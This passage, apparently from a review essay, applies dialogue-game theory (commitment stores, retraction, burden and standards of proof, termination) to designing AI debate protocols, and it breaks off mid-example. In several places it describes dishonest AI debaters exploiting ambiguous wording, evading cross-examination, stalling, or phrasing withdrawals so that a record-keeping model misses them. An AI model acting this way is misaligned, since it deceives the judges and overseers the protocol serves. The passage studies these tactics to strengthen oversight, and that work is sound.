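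These replies support keeping the debaters as rivals, but they don't justify forbidding concessions. A designer could keep the rivalry and still let a debater give up a premise, or even its answer, if an early concession reduced the debater's reward less than a failed defence did.

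## Commitment: holding a debater to what it has said

A debater can give up a premise only if there is a record that it held the premise. The commitment store is that record. *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (Moore and Hobbes, 1996) compares it to a slate that anyone can inspect.

The separation of commitment from belief goes back to Hamblin. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed" and defined legal dialogues entirely by what the players say. After the question "Is it the case that p?", for example, the other player must say that p, that not p, or that they are not sure. Moore and Hobbes see this as an advantage for computing, because machines can argue under such rules without anyone having to grant that they have beliefs.

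The drawback is that a debater can lie without breaking the commitment rules, as long as it lies consistently. The rules can expose a lie only when it contradicts another of the debater's statements or implies something the judge knows to be false.

### Three designs

Hamblin's game has two players, White and Black, each with a commitment store. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, consider defining a store as everything that follows from a player's beliefs, but they reject this for Hamblin's game because any proposition has infinitely many consequences and Hamblin's stores are finite. A player's store can therefore contain "the car has an airbag" and "if it has an airbag, it is safe" without containing "it is safe". Further rules have to determine whether the player must accept the conclusion.

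Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, leaves this to the opponent. Suppose Olga has both propositions about airbags in her store and asks why the car is safe. Paul can demand that she resolve the conflict, and she must accept that the car is safe or withdraw one of the propositions. He can make the same demand if her commitments contradict each other. The demand covers only immediate consequences, which people would find it bizarre to deny. From p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", q follows immediately but r does not, so a player doesn't have to answer for every remote consequence of what they have said.

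Mackenzie's game also treats silence as consent. A claim enters both players' commitment stores at once, and the hearer can remove it only by challenging it. This is tolerable when players make one statement per turn, as in the version Moore and Hobbes describe, because the hearer can challenge each statement as it comes. But an AI debater might fit ten claims into 100 words, and its opponent would accept by default any it had no room to challenge.

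Walton and Krabbe's 1995 game divides each player's commitment store into assertions and concessions. A player's assertions include the premises of that player's own arguments, while the concessions are propositions the player has accepted from the other side. The opponent can demand reasons for an assertion but not for a concession. When Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, Paul can use that in his arguments, but he cannot ask her to prove it. If she had to defend whatever she conceded, she would have good reason to dispute the airbag too. A player who uses a conceded proposition as a premise thereby asserts it, and from then on has a duty to defend it.

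The table compares these rules with the common ones that Prakken collected.

| Move | Common rules | Mackenzie | Walton and Krabbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | φ enters the speaker's store | φ enters both stores | no such move, as players declare their claims beforehand |
| why φ | no change | φ leaves the challenger's store and enters the hearer's | no change |
| φ since S | at least S enters the speaker's store | S and "if S then φ" enter both stores | S and "if S then φ" enter the speaker's assertions |
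| concede φ | φ enters the speaker's store | no such move, as silence has this effect | φ enters the speaker's concessions |
| retract φ | φ leaves the speaker's store | φ leaves the speaker's store | φ leaves the speaker's store, if nothing left there implies it |

Committing a speaker to "if S then φ" exposes the unstated step in an argument, but it also makes every argument deductive. In Walton and Krabbe's game, Olga would have to concede or challenge "if the car has an airbag, it is safe" in her next turn. If she conceded it, she would have to accept that the car is safe or take something back. She could not say that airbags usually make a car safe but this one is an exception. Prakken also finds no natural place in the game for Paul's undercutting reply about the newspapers. Most questions people would want an AI debate to settle involve reasons that support a conclusion without guaranteeing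 it.

### What the record is for

Prakken lists four uses for commitments, the most obvious of which is enforcing consistency. One of his own systems requires every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent, whereas Mackenzie leaves it to the opponent to object. Mackenzie's approach seems better suited to a weak judge, because comparing two statements that an opponent has picked out is much easier than checking a whole transcript for contradictions.

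Once a debater has asserted a premise, its opponent can also use that premise without having to defend it against that debater. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues go further and tell the judge to treat any claim both debaters agree on as true, because the judge should assume that at least one debater is honest. This advice would be dangerous if combined with Mackenzie's rule about silence, since a claim that nobody had time to challenge would then count as true.

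Commitments can also decide the outcome, as they do in pure persuasion. They could settle some AI debates early even when there is a judge, because the judge has little left to decide once a debater retracts its answer.

Finally, commitments create duties to reply. Most systems attach the duty to a move, so a speaker must respond when somebody challenges a claim. Walton and Krabbe attach it to the contents of the commitment store, so an opponent can demand reasons for any assertion still in it, however long ago the speaker made it. In a three-round debate, this rule would let a debater demand reasons in round 3 for an assertion its opponent made in round 1. How much support the speaker must then give depends on the burden of proof.

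### Taking things back

If debaters can retract claims without penalty, they can make a doubtful claim and drop it only if the opponent attacks it. Prakken's list of typical replies contains no reply to a retraction, so a retraction ends the exchange over that claim. In his illustration of Walton and Krabbe's game, White argues for a conclusion from two premises that Black has already accepted. Black then accepts that the premises imply the conclusion. To avoid conceding the conclusion, Black retracts one of the premises and does not have to explain what was wrong with it.

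Inquiry dialogues generally ban retraction, but in AI debate a ban would force a debater to keep defending its mistakes. It is probably better to allow retraction but keep the claim on the record, marked as withdrawn. The judge could then see which claims a debater had dropped and what prompted it to drop them, and could also notice when a critic agrees with an answer and later reverses.

Another problem arises when a speaker retracts a conclusion but keeps the premises that imply it. At the end of his dialogue with Olga, Paul retracts "safe" but never retracts "airbag". Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, his argument also committed him to "if airbag then safe", so he cannot retract "safe" until he gives up one of those two premises. Mackenzie's rules allow the retraction, but Olga can demand that he resolve the conflict. In Prakken's own system, Paul can keep the airbag as a reason for thinking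 the car safe and accept that the speed outweighs it.

Someone has to notice such conflicts, and in ordinary prose they are seldom as neat as "p" and "if p then q". *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) uses a language model to find them. A human expert builds a position from commitments and denials, and the model flags sets of these that may be inconsistent. The expert can retract or reword part of the position, or contest the alleged conflict. The system records a conflict as real only if the expert accepts it, so a false alarm takes up one turn, but a conflict that the model misses goes unrecorded.

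This works because the expert wants a coherent position. A debater trying to win would contest every alleged conflict, and the judge would have to decide whether each one was real.

### The student's alibi

Prakken's review includes a cross-examination in which the order of the questions is essential. A witness says that the suspect was at home with her on the day of the crime. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether that day was in the summer holiday, and she says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks her to agree that all students are away during the summer holiday.

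The witness commits herself to two seemingly harmless facts before she knows why they matter. If the prosecutor had asked the last question first, she could have seen the trap and planned her answers to avoid it. Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, finds the same method in Socrates and in critical interviews, where pointed questions push a speaker into one commitment after another until the commitments conflict.

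Formal systems don't handle the prosecutor's line of questioning well. Prakken's framework requires each move to attack or surrender to an earlier one, and "Are you a student?" does neither. The games of Mackenzie and of Walton and Krabbe have a question move that would permit it, but they also permit pointless questions. A rule strict enough to exclude those may also exclude the prosecutor's, because the point of the prosecutor's questions is hidden until the end.

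The trap isn't perfect either, because the witness can answer that she stayed in town that summer. Her two commitments contradict the alibi only if every student was away, and she never agreed to that.

### Words that change their meaning

Barnes and colleagues had people debate tricky physics questions, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or asking a new question in return. The researchers therefore made the debaters pick one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone.

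When arguments were limited to 250 characters, the claims turned out to be ambiguous. In one of the team's examples, a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, two of them between 5 and 10. The true total is four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 lies in that range, and the claim about two primes is false. If it includes 5, that claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach its total. The debater can choose whichever meaning protects the part of the claim being challenged.

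In general, the debater argues "X, and if X then Y, so Y", where X is true on one reading but implies Y only on another, on which it is false. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble in it, a debater argued that the water spills over because the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but water would spill over only if the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, increased too.

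The judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to be brief. An ordinary commitment store doesn't help much either. A debater can leave "The displacement increases" in the store throughout the debate, never retracting or contradicting it, while changing what it means. The honest debater can ask for a definition, but by then its opponent may know which part of the argument is under attack and can define the term accordingly.

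### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy is to put the question to a copy of the debater from the moment when it wrote the disputed text, without access to anything that happened afterwards. The questioner and the copy each have 200 characters. This exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the questioner can show it to the judge in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to both the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling water. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the premise, since the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the inconsistency.

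Cross-examination extends the ordinary commitment rule by holding a debater not only to what it has said but also to what it would have said if asked at the time. The debater therefore has to settle the details of its argument when it makes the argument, or risk giving inconsistent answers later. The prosecutor in the alibi case gets a similar effect by hiding the purpose of the questions. In cross-examination, the effect comes from questioning a copy that has not seen the later attack and so cannot adapt its answer to it.

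Barnes and colleagues report a proof that, in the idealised model, cross-examination extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class containing the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Without cross-examination, debate can fail when a computation is so large that the judge could not read a description of its state at even one step. The dishonest debater describes the starting, middle and final states vaguely, and the honest one cannot show which half contains the error, because the description of the middle state can be read to fit either half.

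The honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater about single bits of these states. A copy from the start of the debate does not know which half will be attacked. If the copies' usual answers together describe one definite history of the computation, a false result means that this history contains a wrong step, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute to that step. If the dishonest debater then changes a bit to hide the error, a fresh copy will probably contradict it. The argument assumes that both debaters are instances of the same model, so that each can predict how the other would answer.

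None of this is possible with people, who cannot forget the last half-hour. The team proposed two substitutes:

- **Backtracking.** When a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debate returns to that point. The debater fixes its answer there, and the two replay what follows. This needs good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking forever.
- **Teams of two.** Each debater has a partner outside the room. When someone suspects a debater of changing its meaning, that debater's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's own partner then tries to tell which answer came from the partner who had not seen the rest. A correct guess wins the debate.

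The researchers had not tested the second scheme when they described it. With language models, a designer can cut the transcript at the right place and rerun the model as many times as needed.

The rules let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes, so a dishonest debater could present random variation as a contradiction. If an honest debater's copies give the intended answer 95% of the time and vary at random otherwise, the chance that at least one of ten answers differs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely remove the problem.

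Barnes and colleagues think the most likely weakness of cross-examination is evasion. When questioned, a copy of the debater might say that the question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. They argue that a debater who refuses to commit to a claim should not be able to use it later, because its opponent can quote the refusal. This works only if the judge can tell an evasive answer from a careful one. Cross-examination also cannot expose a flaw that neither debater can find. This problem led to other protocols, such as doubly-efficient debate.

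### Keeping the record by machine

Someone also has to maintain the commitment store when a debate is in ordinary prose. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for conversation and question answering with language models. The program was not designed for debate, but it keeps much the same record that a debate would need.

A language model called the Interpreter classifies each utterance by what it does, using eight categories such as observing, hypothesising, supporting, undermining and revising. A conventional program then updates a model of what the speakers know and find plausible, a set of arguments with the attacks between them, a list of each speaker's public commitments, and the links from each claim to the claims it depends on. Each claim is also marked as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

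To check a new statement, the program finds the matching claim and follows its links to the claims that support it. The statement counts as grounded only if every claim in the chain is active or resolved. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links in the other direction and lists everything that depended on it. It keeps the withdrawn premise on the record and leaves people to reconsider the conclusions.

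In one scenario, three colleagues choose a software library on the assumptions that their documents are short, that people edit them in bursts, and that nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running documents. One colleague, Bob, records his dissent but does not block the decision. If someone later confirms the plan, the program flags only the choice of library.

He and colleagues tested five language models on questions about facts that changed partway through. For comparison, the same models also answered using ordinary retrieval, which searches the text for relevant passages but doesn't track what has been withdrawn. Ranges in the table cover the five models, and the last two rows give averages.

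| Test | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, first two revisions all answered correctly | 36–51% | 51–63% |
| Logic problems, all seven answered correctly | 12–28% | 16–35% |
| Updated facts, one fact needed | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Updated facts, several linked facts needed | 4–13% | 64–74% |
| Long conversations, no premise revised | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Long conversations, some premise revised | 0.202 | 0.249 |

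In long conversations, the verifier helped when somebody had revised a premise and made almost no difference otherwise, as one would expect if the benefit comes from tracking withdrawals. Its largest gain was on questions about linked facts, but only part of that gain came from leaving replaced facts out of the search. With GPT-4o-mini, that step raised accuracy on these questions from 6.5% to 22.8%, and accuracy reached 71.5% when the program also followed links from one fact to the next.

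Retraction also requires following the whole chain of links from the withdrawn premise. In 64 cases where the benchmark supplied the correct links, checking only the claims that rested directly on the premise gave the complete answer in 13, while following the whole chain gave it in all 64. GPT-4o got 61 right by reading a full case outline, so the program's main advantages here are that it is faster and guarantees a correct answer when the links are correct.

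The guarantee covers only the recorded links, so if the Interpreter misreads a sentence, the program reasons correctly from a wrong record. On logic problems with clearly stated edits, GPT-4o as Interpreter caught 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that mattered. On a more natural 13-turn conversation between engineers, the best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled only 63% of turns entirely correctly, even with full definitions and a summary of the current state. On the four turns where the engineers' view of the problem shifted, which are the kind a debate depends on, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 30% correctly and GPT-4o 50%. Newer models would probably do better.

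Debaters would also have a reason to mislead the Interpreter. He and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the conversation record that the Interpreter reads, but debaters write that record themselves. A debater could learn to withdraw a claim in words that the Interpreter does not recognise as a withdrawal. The claim would then stay active on the record after the debater had abandoned it in the argument.

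The test for grounding is also too strict for some debates. Because every claim in the chain must stand, a conclusion with five independent reasons becomes ungrounded when one of them falls, even if the other four are enough to support it. A version for debate would need to record which reasons work jointly and which support the conclusion independently. Requiring debaters to mark concessions and retractions explicitly could leave the Interpreter less to infer, but it would still have to infer the links between claims and reasons from the text.

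## Burden of proof: who must show what, and how strongly

The burden of proof concerns whether a debater has given enough support for a claim, and who loses if neither side has. A commitment store doesn't settle these questions, because it only lists what each debater has claimed. Much of the work on burden of proof comes from law, because a court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor.

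### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three duties that lawyers sometimes confuse:

- **Burden of persuasion.** The party with this burden loses the issue if the judge or jury is still unconvinced at the end.
- **Burden of production.** The party with this burden must bring some evidence before the issue gets a hearing. If it brings none, the judge decides the issue against it as a matter of law.
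- **Tactical burden.** This falls on whichever party would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now.

The law assigns the burdens of persuasion and production. Nobody assigns the tactical burden, which depends on the arguments so far.

The main example is a murder trial. Killing someone with intent is murder, unless the killer acted in self-defence. The prosecution must produce evidence of the killing and the intent, and must persuade the court of both. It doesn't have to anticipate every excuse, so the defence must produce some evidence of self-defence. Once the defence has done so, the prosecution must persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence.

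| What happens | Who then has the tactical burden | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves a killing with intent | Defence | The court would convict |
| A witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Prosecution | There is now doubt about self-defence |
| Another witness says the accused had time to run away | Defence | The threat no longer seems serious |
| The defence shows that this other witness is a friend of the victim | Prosecution | The evidence of a threat stands again |

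The tactical burden moves after every step, while the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution. The defence meets its burden of production with the testimony about the knife if reasonable people could disagree about self-defence after hearing it. Otherwise, the judge would rule out self-defence and the jury would never consider it.

The tactical burden is heavier for the prosecution, which has to remove doubt, than for the defence, which only has to raise it. Prakken and Sartor model this with two kinds of defeat. When two arguments conflict, one strictly defeats the other if there is sufficient reason to prefer it. Otherwise, the two defeat each other and neither conclusion is established. The party with the burden of persuasion must strictly defeat the other side's objections, while its opponent only needs mutual defeat.

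The burden of persuasion can also be split between the parties. Suppose a plaintiff proves that he made an offer and the defendant accepted it, and she replies that she was insane at the time. She has to persuade the court that she was insane, so if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the contract stands. An AI debate could divide the burden similarly, for instance by requiring the proposer to establish each step of a solution and the critic to establish any claim that the question is defective.

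### Standards of proof

A burden also needs a standard, which fixes how much support is enough. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, built a formal model, also implemented as a program, in which every statement has its own standard. The model links each statement to the arguments for and against it. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold, and a statement is acceptable if it meets its standard. They define three standards, from weakest to strongest:

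- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** at least one defensible argument supports the statement, and no defensible argument opposes it.

The standards give different results for the same arguments:

| Arguments about the statement | Scintilla | Best argument | Dialectical validity |
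|---|---|---|---|
| One for and one against, equally strong | accept | reject | reject |
| One for and one against, with the one for stronger | accept | accept | reject |
| One for, and one against that has a failed premise | accept | accept | accept |

The scintilla standard suits the burden of production but cannot settle a debate, because a statement and its opposite can both meet it. Gordon and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the other two standards.

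They do not define "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for criminal convictions, and leave it to future research. They mention an approach from Prakken and Sartor that keeps the best-argument test but gives one argument priority only if it is much stronger than its rival. For the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard, a slight advantage would be enough. Dialectical validity is strict in a different way, because even a weak objection blocks the statement if the objection's premises hold.

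Gordon and colleagues return to the murder trial to show that the same testimony can lead to different outcomes under different standards of proof. Suppose the testimony about the knife and the testimony about running away are equally strong. In a civil case, the defendant would have to prove self-defence with the better argument, so the claim fails. In a criminal case, self-defence stands unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it, so the claim succeeds.

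Carneades takes the priorities between arguments as input. In a trial, the jury decides which witness is more credible, and in an AI debate the judge would have to make the same kind of comparison. A judge can use the model to work out what follows from their assessment of the arguments, but it can't make a weak judge better at assessing them.

Irving and colleagues' rule that one demonstrated flaw defeats a debater works much like dialectical validity. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a similar rule for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Under the judge's prompt, one verified mismatch is enough to mark the proposer's grid incorrect, but a plausible story is not enough to mark it correct. The judge must work out the puzzle's rule independently and check the grid against it.

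This heavy burden on the proposer makes sense for puzzles, where a single wrong square makes the answer wrong, but not for conclusions that rest on a balance of evidence. The prompt also requires the judge to solve the puzzle, and a judge that can do that needs a debate less.

### Critical questions

Walton's argument schemes are common patterns of reasoning that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In the scheme for expert opinion, a proposition is plausible because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Each scheme has a list of critical questions for challenging the argument. Prakken regards many of these questions as pointers to undercutting or rebutting arguments.

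In the account that Godden and Walton (2007) describe as standard, an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. Asking a critical question defeats that presumption and puts the burden back on the arguer. Theorists disagree about whether questions should be this powerful. Under what Gordon and colleagues call the shifting burden theory, asking is enough to suspend the argument until the arguer answers. Under the backup evidence theory, the questioner must first give some evidence that there is a problem.

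Gordon and colleagues apply each theory to different questions. Carneades has three kinds of premise. Ordinary premises need support from the start. Assumptions hold until someone questions them. Exceptions defeat the argument only if someone supports them. The six questions about expert opinion then divide as follows:

| Question | Treated as | Who must bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is E an expert in the relevant field? | ordinary premise | arguer |
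| Does E's testimony imply A? | ordinary premise | arguer |
| How credible is E as an expert? | assumption | arguer, once asked |
| Does A have evidence behind it? | assumption | arguer, once asked |
| Is E reliable? | exception | questioner |
| Do other experts agree? | exception | questioner |

The guiding principle is that the burden of production should go to the party with better access to the evidence. For example, when an arguer relies on an expert, the questioner should have to produce evidence that the expert is unreliable, because the questioner can point to one occasion when the expert was unreliable, while the arguer can hardly prove that there was never one.

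Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, add that the burden can depend on how someone asks the question. Suppose a person argues for a plan and someone asks whether there are alternatives. If the question is only a probe, the planner can restore the argument by replying, "None that I can think of. Can you?" If the question is meant as an objection, it implies that a suitable alternative exists, and the questioner has to name one. They also hold that a questioner dissatisfied with an answer must show what is wrong with it.

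In an AI debate with word limits, the choice between these theories could decide who wins. A critic can ask all six questions about an expert in about 40 words, and a proposer with 100 words could not answer them all properly. If asking a question shifts the burden of proof, the proposer can lose even when its answer is correct. But if the critic must support every question with evidence, the proposer can assert a step without support, and a critic that cannot prove the step false has no way to challenge it.

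The principle about access to evidence suggests dividing the burden between proposer and critic. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each debater reasons before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The proposer can therefore explain how it reached its answer better than the critic can, so it seems fair to make it support any step on request. A critic that claims a step is wrong should have to say where the error is. A protocol can also reverse the burden after repeated challenges, so that a critic cannot ask "why?" indefinitely.

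An argument's conclusion can be false even if all its critical questions are answered satisfactorily. Walton and Godden accept that such an argument can still fail because of some other consideration. Lumer goes further in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, arguing that many of the schemes are fallacious from an epistemological standpoint. A judge that treated the list of questions as a complete test could accept a bad argument because it fitted a familiar pattern.

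### How models respond to critical questions

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to nine language models. They used 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly preferred answer and scored how well each model defended its verdict. The test had four phases:

1. The model gives its verdict on a dilemma. The researchers collect the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model offers for it, and test each separately.
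2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argument scheme and rewrites its critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the answers. They assess whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also score whether the model's position stayed stable.

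This produced 6,778 scored defences, counting the two judges' scores separately. The judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the rest.

The models rarely gave up their positions, and when they weakened one, they nearly always did it by qualifying a claim. Only 2.1% of defences got the lowest stability score, for contradicting or abandoning the original argument. The averages for each model imply that about 38% got the middle score, for hedging or weakening the position, and about 60% were fully stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable of the nine models, but it qualified its position in 75% of its defences and contradicted or abandoned it in only 9.3%.

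18.2% of defences failed on at least one of the other criteria, usually because the grounds were insufficient. Claims were seldom irrelevant or unreasonable. The defences that scored lowest for grounds were about as long as the best ones but used more words like "might" and "perhaps". Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, though GPT-5.4 failed its defences for insufficiency at nearly the same rate.

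Henselmans and colleagues could not tell whether the models' caveats marked real exceptions or evaded the questions, since both kinds may be worded the same way. The dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against, and nobody in the test replied to the models' answers, although Walton and Godden would expect a dissatisfied questioner to do so. The models also had no opponent and no reward for winning, so trained debaters might behave differently.

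Qualifying a claim is a problem for AI debate because a weaker claim needs less support. A proposer could claim that a drug is safe but, when questioned, defend only the claim that it is safe for most patients. If the judge still credits the proposer with the original claim, the proposer has escaped part of its burden. As with retractions, keeping the original claim on the record would help the judge check whether the qualified claim is enough to support the proposer's answer.

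### The judge's default verdict

A presumption stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Walton notes in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* that there are many competing theories of presumption and none is widely accepted yet. In AI debate, a judge that must return a verdict will do so even when the arguments have not convinced it. The verdict it tends to return in those cases works as a presumption, whether or not anyone chose it.

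In the ARC-AGI prompt, the explicit default is that an answer is incorrect unless the judge can verify it. The judge's prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instead requires both sides to prove their claims to the same standard and warns against placing a higher burden on one of them. This is fair to the debaters, but it does not determine who wins if neither side meets the standard. The result may then depend on the judge's existing opinions or the order in which the debaters spoke. In a proposer-critic debate, the judge may trust the proposer by default, and in some experiments judges have endorsed proposers too often.

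In Kenton and colleagues' training, an evenly split judge gives each debater half the reward, but each vote must favor one debater. The judge also decides whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This adds to the critic's burden, because a gap in the proposer's proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

Another option is to let the judge leave the matter open. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator scores each challenge and its rebuttal for logic and ethics, and can find for the critique or the rebuttal, or declare the exchange unresolved. This is more informative than a forced choice, but people still have to decide whether to use the answer in the meantime, and the presumption favours the proposer if they do and the critic if they don't.

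Protocols also need defaults for individual claims. Prakken and Sartor describe a burden of contesting, under which a court accepts any factual claim that the other party does not dispute. In an AI debate with tight word limits, this rule, like Mackenzie's rule that silence is consent, would treat debaters as accepting claims they had no room to dispute. Prakken and Sartor also describe a burden of claiming. In Dutch civil procedure, for example, a defendant who wants to rely on an exception must say so at the first opportunity. Under a similar rule for AI debate, the judge would disregard any new line of argument in the final round, when the opponent can no longer reply.

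### Choosing the threshold

Which default is best depends on how often the answers are correct and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, given how the debate went. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and r the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pr. Accepting is therefore better when

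p > a / (a + r).

The threshold is 50% if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, and a critic attacks each one. Assume that when the answer is correct, the critic's objections clearly fail in 60% of debates, clearly succeed in 10%, and leave the matter unresolved in 30%. When the answer is wrong, the objections clearly succeed in 60%, clearly fail in 10%, and leave the matter unresolved in 30%. These figures are invented for illustration.

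| Result of the debate | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Chance the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections fail | 420 | 30 | 93% |
| Unresolved | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Objections succeed | 70 | 180 | 28% |

If the proposer has the burden of persuasion, the judge accepts an answer only when the objections to it fail. If the critic has the burden, the judge also accepts answers that the debate leaves unresolved. In the penalties below, a false rejection counts as 1.

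| Burden on | False acceptances | False rejections | Total cost if a = 1 | Total cost if a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 30 | 280 | 310 | 550 |
| Critic | 120 | 70 | 190 | 1,150 |

Moving the burden from the critic to the proposer prevents 90 false acceptances but adds 210 false rejections. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 210/90, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false rejection. At that ratio, an answer needs a 70% chance of being correct to justify accepting it, which is the chance that an unresolved answer is correct. If a false acceptance were 20 times as bad, the threshold would be about 95%, and even answers that survived every objection would not reach it. Rejecting every answer would then be better than relying on these debates.

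The burden of proof should also depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. If only 400 of the 1,000 answers were correct and the debates were just as reliable, an unresolved answer would have a 40% chance of being correct. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the burden should then be on the proposer, which gives 220 errors instead of 280. In general, if b is the base rate, the judge should accept an answer when the debate's result is more than (a/r) × (1 − b)/b times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. When the errors are equally bad, this threshold is about 0.43 for a base rate of 70% and 1.5 for a base rate of 40%. In this example, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be left unresolved, so the ratio for an unresolved debate is 1. The judge should therefore accept an unresolved answer when the base rate is 70% and reject it when the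 base rate is 40%.

The same figures can be used to calculate the value of an "unresolved" verdict. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad and the base rate is 70%, accepting all 300 unresolved answers leads to 90 errors, or 0.3 per answer. Sending them to a reliable expert is then worthwhile if the effort of each review counts for less than 0.3 of an error. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the alternative to review is to reject all 300, which loses 210 correct answers, or 0.7 per answer. Review is then worthwhile if its effort counts for less than 0.7 of a false rejection.

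These calculations treat the debaters' behaviour as fixed, but training would change it. When the proposer has the burden, a critic can win by creating doubt. If critics learned to turn half of the successful defences into unresolved debates, the judge would reject 490 of the 700 correct answers instead of 280. When the critic has the burden, a proposer with a wrong answer can win by keeping the debate unresolved. If proposers learned to do this in half of the debates they would otherwise lose, the judge would accept 210 of the 300 wrong answers instead of 120. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic came to win the judge over on almost every problem. A designer who sets the burden using debates between untrained models would therefore have to repeat the measurements as training proceeds.

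## Relevance and termination: when a dialogue stalls

A debater that gains from an unresolved debate has a reason to stall. How likely stalling is to work depends on the rules for which replies count and when the dialogue ends.

### Ending, agreeing and being right

Philosophers usually let a persuasion dialogue end when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Under that rule, the dialogue ends only if the disagreement is settled, so it may never end. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) uses the mathematical definition, under which a dialogue terminates when no legal move remains. The players may still disagree at that point, and even if they agree, what they agree on may be false.

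Suppose Ann says that the museum is open today. Ben asks why, and Ann answers that its website lists opening hours for Mondays. In fact, the museum is closed for a public holiday. The dialogue could continue in several ways:

| What happens next | Ends | Agreement | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks why he should trust the website, then questions Ann's answer, and so on | no | no | no |
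| The rules allow only three moves | yes | no | no |
| Ben concedes that the museum is open | yes | yes | no |
| Ben mentions the holiday, and Ann accepts that the museum is closed | yes | yes | yes |

An AI debate with a fixed number of rounds always ends, though never in agreement if the rules forbid concessions.

### The endless "why"

Many dialogue games allow Ben's repeated questions. White claims p, Black asks why, White gives q as a reason, Black asks why q, and so on. In his 2006 review, Prakken observes that proving termination generally requires players to take their premises from a fixed stock, either the context or their own beliefs. If the stock is finite and nobody may repeat a move, the players must eventually run out of moves.

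A dialogue with a finite stock of statements can still go on forever if nothing limits repetition, because White could keep defending p with q and q with p. Mackenzie's game blocks this circle by forbidding White to claim p again while Black's challenge to p stands. But White can still give a new reason each time, so the dialogue may never end. Black and Hunter's inquiry dialogue always ends because it has both a finite stock and a limit on repetition.

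Language models have no comparable stock of premises, since they can write a new reason for almost any claim, true or false. Prakken sees a similar difficulty with people, who learn from each other, consult databases and ask for advice during a dialogue. They rarely run out of attacks, so he thinks formal termination results have limited practical value.

### A ban that ends the dialogue too soon

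A ban on repetition can also stop a dialogue before the players have said what matters. Prakken shows this with a protocol by researchers from Toulouse and Liverpool. A player who hears a claim must concede it unless they have a stronger argument against it. If they cannot concede, they must assert the opposite or, if they cannot do that either, ask why. Players give reasons only when asked, and nobody may repeat a move.

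Prakken gives his example in symbols, but a late train can illustrate it. White knows that there is snow on the line and that snow makes the train late. Black believes, less firmly, that the train will be on time.

1. White claims that the train will be late.
2. Black's own belief outweighs White's bare claim, so Black claims that the train will not be late.
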